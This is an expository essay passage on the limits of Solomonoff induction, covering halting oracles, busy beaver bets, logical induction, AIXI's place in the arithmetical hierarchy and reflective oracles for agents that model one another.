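Let C be the number of ways to arrange k heads among n flips. A coin of any bias gives all C arrangements the same probability, so each gets at most 1/C. Laplace's rule gives each of them 1/((n + 1) × C). The rule therefore loses at most log₂(n + 1) points more than someone who knows the bias χ, which is about 20 points in a million flips. The prior's extra loss is at most that plus the length of a short program for Laplace's rule. Its predictions for this coin therefore become very good, although it gives no weight to the exact law.

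### The aliens' box

In *is induction unformalizable?* (Dai 2005), aliens tell us that some physical laws of our universe are noncomputable. They offer to sell us black boxes that solve the halting problem, answering one query per hour, and give us a free sample that we may not open. Our best scientists test it in every way they can think of and find nothing wrong. But the artificial intelligence that protects Earth from interstellar fraud uses a prior like Solomonoff's. It announces that halting oracles have probability zero, so the box must have been right by chance, and it forbids the sale.

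The probability of zero is correct. A machine using fair coin flips has no positive chance of printing all the values of H, so each computable predictor gives that endless sequence probability zero, and so does any weighted average of them. No evidence can change this, because Bayes' rule never raises a probability from zero. Dai concludes that the prior fails to capture our intuitive idea of induction, since some evidence could persuade us to believe in noncomputable phenomena.

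But "pure chance" is wrong. Suppose the scientists ask about the first 2^20 pairs of program and input, which would take them about 120 years. A program can work out all the answers from the number of these pairs that halt, which has at most 21 binary digits. So the mixture includes a predictor that gets every answer right, and its program needs only about 30 bits besides some fixed instructions. The mixture therefore loses at most 30 points plus the length of those instructions, while a predictor that treated the answers as coin flips would lose over a million. The mixture soon gives the right answer a high probability nearly every time.

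The AI should therefore have predicted that the box would probably go on working for a while. But it must also be certain that the box will eventually give a wrong answer, even when it doesn't expect the next answer to be wrong. This combination of beliefs is strange, and I think Dai's objection still holds in this form.

Building the prior from programs that can consult an oracle for H gives the aliens' claim a positive probability, but it still gives probability zero to a box that computes H′, the halting function for programs with such an oracle. Dai points out that the same problem arises whatever kind of computer we start from.

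He had earlier proposed skipping all these levels by replacing programs with descriptions in the language of set theory. If the language has n symbols, each description of length l adds 1/n^l to the weight of the object it describes. H, H′ and everything else in the arithmetical hierarchy then get positive weight. But a device that decides the truth of every statement of set theory gets none, because by Tarski's argument the language can't define its own truths. Dai thinks such a device is very unlikely but not impossible.

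### Methods of reasoning in place of worlds

Eliezer Yudkowsky gave a different answer in the 2009 discussion that Dai started. He said that the prior is meant to do at least as well as any computable probability distribution that someone could apply to the universe, not to assume that the universe itself is computable. If a person believes in noncomputable physics but uses computable reasoning to turn this belief into predictions, the mixture already includes that reasoning. Dai agreed that a computable human couldn't beat the prior at prediction just by believing in noncomputable physics.

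Christopher King developed this reply in 2023, arguing that we should think of the programs in the mixture as methods of reasoning rather than possible worlds. The prior then relies only on the original Church–Turing thesis, which is about what people can compute by following rules, and not on the physical one.

King imagines Bob, a human, and Alice, who uses the Solomonoff prior. Bob finds an orb in space and concludes that it emits the digits of Ω, because the first two match the ones he has calculated. Alice thinks two digits are weak evidence, and points out that Bob can't predict the next one because he can't compute Ω. The later digits are as unpredictable as coin flips to any computable predictor, so Alice can predict them as well as Bob can.

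Bob then uses the orb's digits to work out which programs halt, and so predicts that mathematicians will prove certain theorems. Alice can do this too. A commenter objected that she would treat each success as a coincidence, since she gives no weight to the hypothesis that the orb emits Ω. King replied that the mixture contains programs that treat the digits as random but use them to predict other things.

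He mentions a simpler case, in which a pair of orbs emit the same digits. Suppose they emit Ω in binary, and we see a digit from the first orb, then the same digit from the second, and so on. A short program can give probability 1/2 to each digit from the first orb and then predict with certainty that the second will repeat it. After 1,000 digits from each orb, this program has lost 1,000 points, and the prior has lost at most 1,000 plus the program's length. If the prior's predictions had not reflected the repetition, it would have lost about 2,000.

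Bob's method for predicting theorems needs Levin's broader mixture. To extract halting answers from Ω, he has to wait until the total for halted programs reaches the orb's number. If the orb's digits are wrong, that may never happen, and his method would then stop making predictions. The narrower mixture excludes any method that could stop this way, even one that always works on the digits that actually arrive.

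King's version shows that believing in an oracle gives a computable person at most a limited advantage in logarithmic loss. But Bob can still ask how likely it is that the universe contains a halting oracle, and the prior gives no sensible answer. King admits at the end that he doesn't know the answer either.

### A sequence that makes every guess wrong

Dai tested Yudkowsky's reply with a game in which each player must guess the next bit outright. A being with a hypercomputer calculates which bit is more likely under the Solomonoff prior and makes the next bit the opposite one. If 0 and 1 are equally likely, the player using the prior guesses 0 by convention, so the being makes the next bit 1.

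The prior now guesses every bit wrong. The strategy "always guess 0" is right whenever a 0 comes, which happens infinitely often. If there were only finitely many 0s, the sequence would contain only 1s from some point on. Some program could predict that sequence perfectly, so the prior's total loss on it would be finite, and the prior would eventually give the next 1 a probability above 1/2. It would then guess 1, so the next bit would be 0, which is a contradiction. The lead of "always guess 0" over the prior therefore grows without limit.

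The prior's logarithmic loss still stays within the bound. The prior assigns each bit that occurs a probability of at most 1/2, so its loss on the first n bits is at least n. A predictor that always assigns probability 1/2 has a loss of exactly n. If that predictor's program is 20 bits long, the prior's loss is at most n + 20.

The prior must therefore approach probabilities of 1/2 very fast. If it gives the next bit a probability of 1/2 − e, it loses at least 2.88 × e points more than the coin predictor. These extra losses total at most 20 points, so the values of e add up to less than 7, however long the game lasts. Almost all the wrong guesses come from tiny differences between the two probabilities.

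We can also work out how often "always guess 0" is right. Suppose that at least 51% of the first million bits were 0s. A predictor that always gives 0 a probability of 0.51 would then lose at most about 999,712 points. If its program were shorter than 288 bits, the prior would lose less than a million points, but we know it loses at least a million. So if the program is that short, fewer than 51% of the bits are 0s, and the same argument applied to 1s shows that more than 49% are.

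| Predictor, after a million rounds | Wrong guesses | Logarithmic loss |
|---|---|---|
| Solomonoff prior | 1,000,000 | between 1,000,000 and 1,000,020 |
| Always guess 0 | fewer than 510,000 | infinite, if it claims to be certain |
| Always say 1/2 | doesn't choose | 1,000,000 |

The sequence is noncomputable, since the prior's loss on any computable sequence is finite. It shows that a predictor can do well by logarithmic loss and still guess badly, but it doesn't refute Yudkowsky's claim about probabilities.

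### Having to act

*does solomonoff always win* compares this game of forced guesses, in which a computable player can pull ahead without limit, with two others in which she can't. In one, the players state probabilities and receive logarithmic scores. In the other, they bet their money at even odds and can't go into debt. A player who splits her money between 0 and 1 in proportion to her probabilities will multiply it by 2^n × μ(x) in n rounds. The prior's bound then means that a player with a 10-bit program can never have more than 2^10 = 1,024 times as much as a player who uses the prior and started with the same sum.

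Yudkowsky replied that the defeating sequence requires an adversary who is strictly more intelligent than the predictor. In worlds without such "devilish" environments, he expected good probabilities to lead to good decisions. According to the post, he would need a prior over all possible worlds, including noncomputable ones, to show that devilish environments are rare. This seems right to me as a point about proof, though most of us would think it very unlikely that we'll meet Dai's hyperintelligent being. Dai then looked for a game without an adversary, using bets on busy beaver numbers.

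Any fixed rule that guesses 0 or 1 has the same weakness as Solomonoff's prior, because some sequence does the opposite of what it guesses every time. One commenter suggests that the player choose at random among computable strategies, giving more weight to those that have done well so far. The adversary may know the probabilities but not the player's random choices. The player's shortfall against the best computable strategy can then grow with the square root of the number of rounds, rather than staying within a constant as the commenter claims. Still, with suitable settings, the player would on average make at most about 2,600 more mistakes in a million rounds than any particular strategy with a 20-bit program.

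Randomising doesn't help if one choice can't be undone. In another example from the comments, the player chooses 1 or −1 in the first round, the world then chooses 1 or −1, and the player receives the product of the two numbers in every later round. Whatever probabilities the player uses, there is a world where the expected payoff is zero or less in every later round, while a trivial strategy earns 1 per round. An agent whose actions have lasting effects therefore can't get the kind of guarantee that a predictor that only observes gets from the prior.

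### Berry's paradox for priors

Dai had opened the 2009 discussion with an argument against every possible universal prior. For any prior P over the natural numbers that we can define briefly, there is a smallest number r to which P gives a probability below 1/2^1,000,000, because at most 2^1,000,000 numbers can have a probability at least that high. That describes r in a couple of lines, so a prior that favours objects with short descriptions should give r a much higher probability than P does.

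In the discussion, Abram Demski asked whether the argument works without assuming that only the length of a description matters. Dai answered with a version about dominance, simplified here. For n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, let xₙ be the smallest number not yet chosen to which P gives a probability below 1/4^n. Define a new prior P′ that gives xₙ the probability 1/2^n. P′ makes xₙ more than 2^n times as likely as P does, so no constant multiple of P is at least as large as P′ everywhere, which means P does not dominate P′.

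If P is computable up to any requested precision, a program can find suitable numbers xₙ, so P′ is computable too. No computable prior can therefore match every computable hypothesis, as Solomonoff's does. If P is the Solomonoff prior, finding the numbers xₙ takes an oracle, and P′ isn't one of the computable hypotheses that P is guaranteed to match. In general, P′ belongs at most one level above P in a hierarchy of increasingly rich languages. P′ is therefore not paradoxical, just as Berry's phrase is harmless once we specify the language. But the argument does rule out a prior that dominates all the priors we could define.

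Demski drew attention to a larger prior by Jürgen Schmidhuber, which gives weight to programs that may revise their earlier output, provided each bit eventually settles. One such program makes guesses that settle on the digits of χ, so a box that reports the halting function gets positive probability. However, this prior is not even limit-computable, whereas Solomonoff's is. Demski suggested that we could still partly approximate it by searching for proofs that particular programs settle. He also noted that other noncomputable priors dominate Solomonoff's, so doing as well as every computable predictor isn't a reason to choose Solomonoff's in particular.

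A computable agent has less reason to care about these larger priors because it can't do the reasoning that would outperform Solomonoff induction, although it can't do Solomonoff induction either.

### A wager on noncomputable worlds

Even if noncomputable hypotheses never improve our predictions, they might affect what we should do. Treutlein (2018), in *A wager against Solomonoff induction*, argues that an agent that gives them probability zero might overlook immense amounts of value. He treats a universe as a set of places where something valuable can exist. A computable universe has only countably many such places, but a noncomputable one might have uncountably many. He therefore recommends giving noncomputable universes some credence. He also suggests that agents in the two kinds of universe might gain from acausal trade, in which agents that can't communicate each act partly for the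 other's benefit because they expect the other to do the same.

The wager gives a reason to care about a zero probability that made almost no difference to prediction. But it has the usual problem of wagers with infinite stakes. If uncountably many valuable places outweigh any countable number, then even a credence of one in 10^100 in such a world would dominate every decision, and so would rival hypotheses that recommend the opposite action. Noncomputability also doesn't require uncountability, since a world that prints the digits of χ forever is noncomputable but can have countably many places.

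### A prior that nobody can use

The defeating sequence can also be used to prove that the Solomonoff prior is noncomputable. Given any computable predictor, a program can build a sequence by always choosing a next bit to which the predictor gives a probability of at most 1/2, so the sequence is computable. The predictor loses at least 1 point per bit on it, while the program that prints the sequence loses nothing. So no computable predictor satisfies the prior's bound. Hilary Putnam used a similar argument in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's attempt to find a formal logic of induction.

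A world that contains a device for computing the prior's predictions must therefore be noncomputable, and the prior gives no weight to such worlds.

*On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) locates several versions of the prior in the arithmetical hierarchy. The predictions are limit-computable, so we can approximate them, but we never know how good the current approximation is. Sterkenburg points out that to make a prediction we have to stop approximating at some point. If a program decides when to stop, the result is a computable predictor, and Putnam's argument applies to it. He also shows that moving up the hierarchy doesn't help. For example, no limit-computable predictor does as well as every limit-computable predictor, because we can repeat Putnam's argument with an oracle for H.

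Sven Neth argued in 2023 that this leaves defenders of the prior with a dilemma. The lengths of programs depend on the programming language. In one language, the shortest program that prints ten 0s may go on printing 0s, while in another it may switch to 1s. Defenders reply that priors based on different languages almost surely come to agree as data accumulate. When critics object that the prior is noncomputable, defenders reply that we can use computable approximations. Neth argues that they can't use both replies, because the approximations need not come to agree.

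To see why, let A and B be two computable approximations, and suppose both receive the sequence that defeats A, on which A never gives the next bit a probability above 1/2. The sequence is computable, so B may give the whole of it a positive probability. If so, B's probability for the next bit approaches 1, and the two approximations' predictions never converge.

Yudkowsky and King showed that no computable reasoner can do much better than the prior, but Neth's objection applies here too, because a reasoner who tries to approximate the prior loses the guarantee that made it attractive. A program can get a weaker guarantee by mixing 1,000 computable predictors with equal weights. On any sequence, even one from a halting oracle, it will lose at most log₂ 1,000, or about 10, points more than the best predictor in the mix. Someone still has to choose the predictors, and Sterkenburg thinks it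 is more useful to examine the assumptions behind such a choice than to aim for universality.

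## How a computable agent can reason about noncomputable quantities

The Solomonoff bound limits how much a computable agent can gain by believing in noncomputable things, provided the agent computes its probabilities. But in the 2009 discussion, Dai pointed out that an agent can define a probability it cannot compute and still prove enough about it to choose between two bets.

### Betting on busy beaver numbers

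Suppose an agent believes that the next symbol is 0 with probability 1/BB(100), and that a correct guess of 0 pays BB(101). To complete the example, let a correct guess of 1 pay 1. Then:

expected payoff of guessing 0 = BB(101) / BB(100)

expected payoff of guessing 1 = 1 − 1/BB(100)

The Busy Beaver function BB never decreases, so the first payoff is at least 1, and the second is less than 1. The agent should therefore guess 0. A program can check this proof, although nobody knows either number.

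If the reward for correctly guessing 0 is only 10^(10^100), the agent should guess 1. BB(100) is at least as large as BB(6), which is far more than twice that reward, so guessing 0 is worth less than 1/2 and guessing 1 is worth more.

The number 1/BB(100) is a single fraction, so it is computable, although we don't know which program computes it. But if the agent has to bet repeatedly, and 0 has probability 1/BB(n) and a payoff of BB(n + 1) in round n, then its probabilities form a noncomputable function of n. The same proof covers every round. The agent's choices are still trivial to compute, because it always guesses 0.

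Eliezer Yudkowsky doubted that such beliefs could help. He asked how, given the Solomonoff bound, a computable agent could do decisively better at choosing without also doing better at predicting. He wanted an example that didn't rely on a more intelligent adversary.

Abram Demski suggested that the agent's distribution is incompletely specified. The definition of BB fixes the probabilities, but the agent can prove only some facts about them from its axioms. He found it hard to see how the agent would act without knowing the value of either choice. Dai replied that the agent only needs to prove that one choice has a higher expected value than the other. If asked for its probability, the agent could answer "1/BB(100)".

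### A game without an adversary

The next day Dai offered a game to meet Yudkowsky's request. The bits come in runs of 1s, each followed by a single 0, and the run lengths are BB(1), BB(2), BB(4), BB(8) and so on. The first three runs therefore have lengths 1, 6 and 107. In each round, betting on 0 pays 1 if the bit is 0 and nothing otherwise. Betting on 1 always pays 1/2^100.

After the first few runs, a person who knows how the sequence works should always bet on 1. If she bet on 0 until the next 0 arrived, she would win 1, but she would give up 1/2^100 in every round of an extremely long run.

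An agent that uses the Solomonoff prior does worse. After each 0, it assigns a noticeable probability to the next run ending at a length with a short description, such as twice the length of the last run. It bets on 0 in those rounds and loses, because the next busy beaver number has no short description in terms of the earlier ones. Dai estimates that the agent makes this mistake at lengths with descriptions shorter than 100 bits. There are fewer than 2^100 of these, so it loses less than 1 per run this way. But there are infinitely many runs, so the person's lead grows without limit.

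This doesn't contradict the Solomonoff bound. Logarithmic loss rewards the prior for giving some probability to the round in which the 0 finally comes, whereas this game mostly penalizes attempts to predict that round.

The losses matter very little in practice, since the fourth run is already longer than BB(6). Dai anticipated the objection that the losses become too rare, and proposed a sequence in which each run is at most about 2^101 longer than the one before. That sequence is also noncomputable, so both games need a source of noncomputable bits, though neither needs an adversary.

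### When no comparison can be proved

Sometimes the agent can't prove that either choice is better. Let M be the machine described earlier that searches for a contradiction in ZF. Choice C yields 2 if M ever halts and nothing otherwise, while choice D yields 1 either way. If ZF is consistent, D is better, but an agent that reasons in ZF can't prove that M never halts.

Dai said such cases call for a theory of mathematical uncertainty, which he didn't have. He compared his idea with Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself when it can prove the change is an improvement. Dai wanted machines to look for likely improvements as well.

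People already assign probabilities to unsolved mathematical questions. For example, the model that treats the Antihydra sequence as random gives a tiny probability that the machine ever halts, although whether it halts is a mathematical fact. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow this kind of uncertainty, because it assigns probability 1 to everything that follows from the axioms, however long the proof.

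### A market in mathematical statements

In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues introduced logical induction, a computable method that works like a market to assign probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them.

A share in a statement pays 1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. Each day, the market sets prices between 0 and 1 for finitely many statements, and these prices serve as its probabilities. Meanwhile, a theorem prover derives consequences of chosen axioms, such as the Peano axioms, and publishes them.

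Each trader is a program that, on day n, produces a plan for how many shares of each statement to buy or sell at any given prices. It must do this in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps is bounded by a fixed power of n, such as n³. The plan must also be continuous, so that a tiny change in price can't cause a sudden switch from buying to selling.

We value a trader's shares under every assignment of true or false to statements that is consistent with the theorems published so far and the rules for "and", "or" and "not". A trader exploits the market if its possible losses under these assignments never exceed some fixed limit, but its possible gains have no limit. The market satisfies the logical induction criterion if no polynomial-time trader exploits it.

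Garrabrant and his colleagues proved that an algorithm can set such prices. Each day it combines more of the possible traders into one, with limits on how much each can lose, and looks for prices at which the combined trader can gain almost nothing. Suppose there is only one statement, and the combined trader would buy it at 0.6 and sell it at 0.8. The amount it trades varies continuously with the price, so at some price in between it trades nothing. If it would buy at every price, the algorithm sets the price to 1, where buying can't make a profit. With many statements, a fixed-point theorem guarantees that suitable prices exist, and the algorithm searches for fractions close enough to them.

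### What the market learns about halting

"Logical Induction" proves that if a polynomial-time program lists programs m₁, m₂, m₃, … that all halt, then the market's price on day n for "mₙ halts" approaches 1 as n grows.

For example, let mₙ count up to 10↑↑n, a tower of n tens, and then halt. Nobody could run even m₄ to the end. Suppose that the price on day n for "mₙ halts" were below 0.9 on infinitely many days. A trader could buy a share on such a day, wait until the theorem prover confirmed that the program halts, and then buy another. It would never risk more than 0.9 of its original money, and it would gain at least 0.1 on every share, so it would exploit the market. The price must therefore stay at 0.9 or above from some day on, and the same argument works for 0.99 or any other price below 1. (A full proof also has to make the trader's purchases change continuously with the price.)

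If the axioms instead prove, for each mₙ, that it never halts, the price of "mₙ halts" approaches 0. A third theorem shows that when the programs run forever, even if the axioms can't prove it, the price on day n of "mₙ halts within f(n) steps" approaches 0 for any computable function f. So if ZF is consistent, the price on day n of "M halts within 10↑↑n steps" approaches 0.

The price of "M halts" instead settles strictly between 0 and 1, as does the price of any statement that the axioms neither prove nor refute. An agent that uses these prices as probabilities can choose between C and D by taking C only if the price is above 1/2. But no theorem guarantees that the price of "M halts" will end up below 1/2, so the agent might still choose wrongly. The market also can't decide halting in general. Its prices are computable, but no program can compute for every statement when the price will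 be close to its final value.

The theorems limit the traders to polynomial time, but not the market, whose known algorithm is far too slow to use. They also concern the long run, so they don't imply anything about the price of a particular statement, such as "Antihydra halts", on a particular day.

### AIXI

In 2000, Marcus Hutter proposed AIXI, an agent that extends Solomonoff's method from prediction to action. In each step, the agent chooses an action and receives a percept that includes a reward between 0 and 1. A hypothesis about the world is a program that assigns probabilities to the next percept based on all the actions and percepts so far. AIXI combines all such hypotheses into a mixture ξ, with more weight on shorter programs, and uses ξ to plan ahead when choosing actions.

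For an agent with a finite lifetime, let V(h) be the greatest total reward it can expect after history h:

V(h) = the maximum over actions a of the sum over percepts e of ξ(e | h, a) × (reward in e + V(h, a, e))

V is 0 at the end of the agent's life. If the agent lives forever, later rewards count for less, so that the total stays finite.

Suppose there are only two hypotheses about a pair of levers. Under both, the left lever always gives a reward of 0.5. The right lever always gives a reward of 0 under the first hypothesis, which has weight 3/4, and 1 under the second, which has weight 1/4. Pulling the right lever once reveals which hypothesis is true.

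| Steps left | Best expected total after pulling left now | Best expected total after pulling right now |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.875 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 2.125 |

With four steps left, the agent tries the right lever, because it will have time to use what it learns. With three steps left, the two actions are tied.

### Where AIXI lies in the arithmetical hierarchy

*On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves by contradiction that AIXI is noncomputable whatever universal machine we use to define its weights. Suppose that some program computed AIXI's actions. We could then build a computable world that gives reward 0 for as long as the agent does what this program does, and reward 1 forever after it first deviates. This world is among AIXI's hypotheses, with some positive weight w. If AIXI lives in this world, it keeps getting 0 and learns to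 expect almost nothing from carrying on. But its observations never count against the true hypothesis, so it must always expect at least w from deviating. Once it expects less than w from carrying on, it should deviate, which contradicts the assumption that the program computes its actions.

Leike and Hutter also find oracles strong enough to compute different versions of AIXI. H′ is the halting function for programs with an oracle for H, and H″ is the halting function for programs with an oracle for H′. An agent is ε-optimal if its expected reward is always within ε of the best possible.

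| Version of AIXI | Oracle that suffices for exact choices | Oracle that suffices for ε-optimal choices |
|---|---|---|
| Finite lifetime | H′ | H |
| Infinite lifetime, counting only futures that never end | H″ | H′ |
| Infinite lifetime, counting all expected rewards | H′ | H |

The first row treats the lifetime as an input, since for any one fixed lifetime the agent's choices are just a finite table.

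Choosing an exactly optimal action is harder because two actions may have equal values. By improving its approximations, an agent will eventually find the better action if the values differ, but it can never tell from the approximations alone that they are equal. An ε-optimal agent only needs an action whose value is within ε of the best, so it can stop once its approximations are close enough.

The second row comes from Hutter's original definition. Some hypotheses in the mixture may stop producing percepts, as if the world had ended, and the original definition ignores any rewards received before that happens. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and then ends the world, while another gives 0.001 and then nothing forever. An agent using the original definition chooses the second action. Leike and Hutter correct this by counting every reward the agent expects to receive. This also makes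 ε-optimal choices limit-computable, meaning that a program can find them by revising its guesses until they settle. Under the original definition, even ε-optimal choices are not limit-computable for some universal machines.

An agent that already knows the true law of a computable world that never ends can compute ε-optimal choices. AIXI's noncomputability therefore comes from its mixture of hypotheses. These results all ignore running time, and a limit-computable agent might take arbitrarily long before its guess about the next action stops changing.

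### Can an ideal agent guide a real one?

Leike and Hutter think an ideal agent should be at least limit-computable, because otherwise it couldn't guide practical research. A commenter on *Embedded World-Models*, an essay about agents that are part of the world they reason about, doubts that limit computability is enough. The commenter argues that any averaging over hypotheses that a computer can do is already one of the programs in Solomonoff's mixture, so the theory describes only the extra advantage of averaging in a way that no computer can. The commenter notes that the logical induction algorithm also runs more slowly than the strategies it competes with.

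Another commenter replies that in chess, searching every line of play to the end is impossible, but searching a few moves ahead and estimating who is winning works well. The first commenter answers that many series add up to π, and some get close much sooner than others. Knowing that a method would eventually reach the ideal doesn't show that it does well when we stop it early. This is a good objection to treating limit-computability as evidence that an agent can be approximated in practice, but an ideal can still suggest methods worth testing.

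### A world that contains the agent

AIXI's hypotheses are all programs, and no program computes AIXI. So if a second AIXI's actions affect what the first one sees, the first one's hypotheses may all be false. One of them might still match everything that happens, for instance if the second AIXI always takes the same action, but nothing guarantees this.

Adding hypotheses that use an oracle for H is not enough to solve the problem. The argument about the punishing world also applies to programs with that oracle, so an agent that plans with the larger mixture is harder to compute than its new hypotheses.

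Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that players in a repeated game learn to predict one another if each assigns positive probability to what the others will actually do. In game theory, the grain of truth problem is to find a large set of strategies that also contains the best responses to beliefs about that set.

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives a small example. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players choose in each round whether to cooperate or defect. Defecting gives a player a higher payoff in that round whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The example starts with the strategies that cooperate until some chosen round, or until the other player defects, and then defect forever. A player who believes that the other uses one of these strategies has a best response that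 is also one of them. If we add tit for tat, which copies the other player's last move, the set no longer always contains a best response.

### Oracles that answer questions about themselves

Reflective oracles, which Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced in 2015, make a much larger set possible. They answer questions about programs that can flip coins and can also consult the oracle. We ask whether program T outputs 1 on input x with a probability greater than p. The oracle follows two rules:

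- If T outputs 1 with probability greater than p, the oracle answers "yes".
- If T outputs 0 with probability greater than 1 − p, the oracle answers "no".

In all other cases, it may give either answer or choose at random. These cases occur if the probability of a 1 is exactly p, and can also occur if T might run forever.

Suppose T queries the oracle about whether T will output 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is "yes" and 1 if it is "no". If the oracle answered "yes" with probability less than 1/2, T would output 1 with probability greater than 1/2, so the first rule would require the oracle always to answer "yes". If it answered "yes" with probability greater than 1/2, the second rule would require it always to answer "no". The oracle must therefore answer "yes" with probability exactly 1/2. T then outputs 1 with probability 1/2, so neither rule applies.

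We can query a reflective oracle, with p = 1/2, about an ordinary program that outputs 0 or 1 if it halts. The oracle then behaves like Taylor's arbitration oracle, except that it may answer at random if the program runs forever. So no reflective oracle is computable.

However, Leike and colleagues prove that some reflective oracles are limit-computable. Their program builds one in stages:

1. List all possible questions.
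2. At stage k, assign each of the first k questions a probability of "yes", rounded to a multiple of 1/2^k.
3. Run the programs in those questions for k steps, using these provisional answers, and check whether the results already break either rule.
4. If they don't, refine the answers at stage k + 1. If no refinement works, go back and try different answers.

Each stage has finitely many options, and the search never runs out of them because an earlier proof shows that a reflective oracle exists. The program can therefore change its answers at each stage only finitely many times, and in the limit the answers form a reflective oracle.

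No single program can compute H whichever reflective oracle it is given. Such a program would have to work with a limit-computable oracle, and another program could then use H to calculate how that oracle would answer a question about this second program, and do the opposite. Some reflective oracles do provide more information. An oracle's answers about programs that never halt are unconstrained, so they could encode noncomputable information. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) note that not all reflective oracles are limit-computable.

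### Agents that model one another

The agent's hypotheses are all the worlds that a program can compute with one fixed reflective oracle. Leike and colleagues prove that the mixture of these worlds is itself one of them, and that a program with the same oracle can make the best choices under that mixture. The oracle helps the agent compare actions, and either answer is acceptable when two actions are exactly tied. Because such agents are themselves programs with the oracle, a world that contains other agents of this kind is among each agent's hypotheses.

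Wyeth and colleagues use this to prove what Kalai and Lehrer's theorem requires, a step that the 2016 paper had claimed without a full proof. If such agents repeatedly play a known game with computable payoffs, they eventually play almost as in an ε-Nash equilibrium, where nobody could gain more than ε by changing strategy. Take, for example, matching pennies, in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. If the players care little about future rounds, each eventually chooses heads about half the time.

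Dean Foster and Peyton Young proved in 2001 that this kind of learning fails if someone adds a small random real number to each payoff. Two actions then almost never have exactly the same value, so rational players don't randomise, and they can't predict each other while playing their best responses. The new theorem avoids this result because its payoffs are computable and the oracle can make values exactly equal. It therefore doesn't show that players converge when their payoffs contain arbitrary real-valued noise.

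If agents don't know the game, a grain of truth isn't enough for them to reach an equilibrium. Leike and colleagues describe two agents playing matching pennies, each believing that leaving its fixed routine would probably leave it with nothing forever. One always plays heads, and the other repeats heads, heads, tails. Neither tests its belief, so they never reach an equilibrium.

Thompson sampling solves this by forcing agents to explore. The agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities, acts for a while as if it were true, and picks again. In any computable game, even one the players don't know, the probability that each player is within ε of its best response approaches 1. These strategies are limit-computable.

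The agents in these theorems have unlimited computing time and all consult the same reflective oracle. Two reflective oracles can give different answers about programs that never halt, or about ties, so agents that used different oracles might not be among each other's hypotheses. Wyeth and colleagues call the shared oracle a critical assumption and find it hard to justify for separate players, but they think it might be more reasonable for members of a common culture or for parts of a single mind.

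### Agents that predict themselves

A single agent can more naturally use one oracle for everything. In 2023 Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed Self-AIXI, which predicts its own later actions as it would predict another agent's, instead of planning them all, and chooses the best next action given that prediction. Their results assumed that the agent's own strategy was among those it considered possible, but they didn't construct a set of strategies for which this was true. Wyeth and colleagues use a reflective oracle to construct such a set, but leave open another technical condition in the argument that Self-AIXI comes to act like AIXI.

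Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, let an agent's beliefs about itself affect its beliefs about others. Each agent considers hypotheses about the whole universe, including its own actions. A universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents, so an agent whose prior favours short programs expects similar agents to act alike.

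An agent's belief that another player will choose as it does can change what it chooses. Suppose each player in a prisoner's dilemma gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. If an agent thinks the other will make the same choice as it does with probability p, it expects 3p from cooperating and p + 5(1 − p) from defecting, so it expects more from cooperating if p is greater than 5/7. An agent playing against an exact copy of itself would therefore cooperate, although mutual defection is the only equilibrium in standard game theory.

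Decision theorists have long disputed whether it is rational to treat one's own choice as evidence in this way, and computability doesn't settle the dispute. Critics say an agent should consider only what its action causes, and its choice doesn't cause the copy's. Meulemans and colleagues prove that if their agents have a grain of truth, they come to choose nearly the best actions according to their own beliefs. Those beliefs may still be wrong about what would have happened if the agents had acted differently. The grain of truth again comes from reflective oracles, so a real computer could at best approximate these ideal agents, and the size of the error would be unknown.
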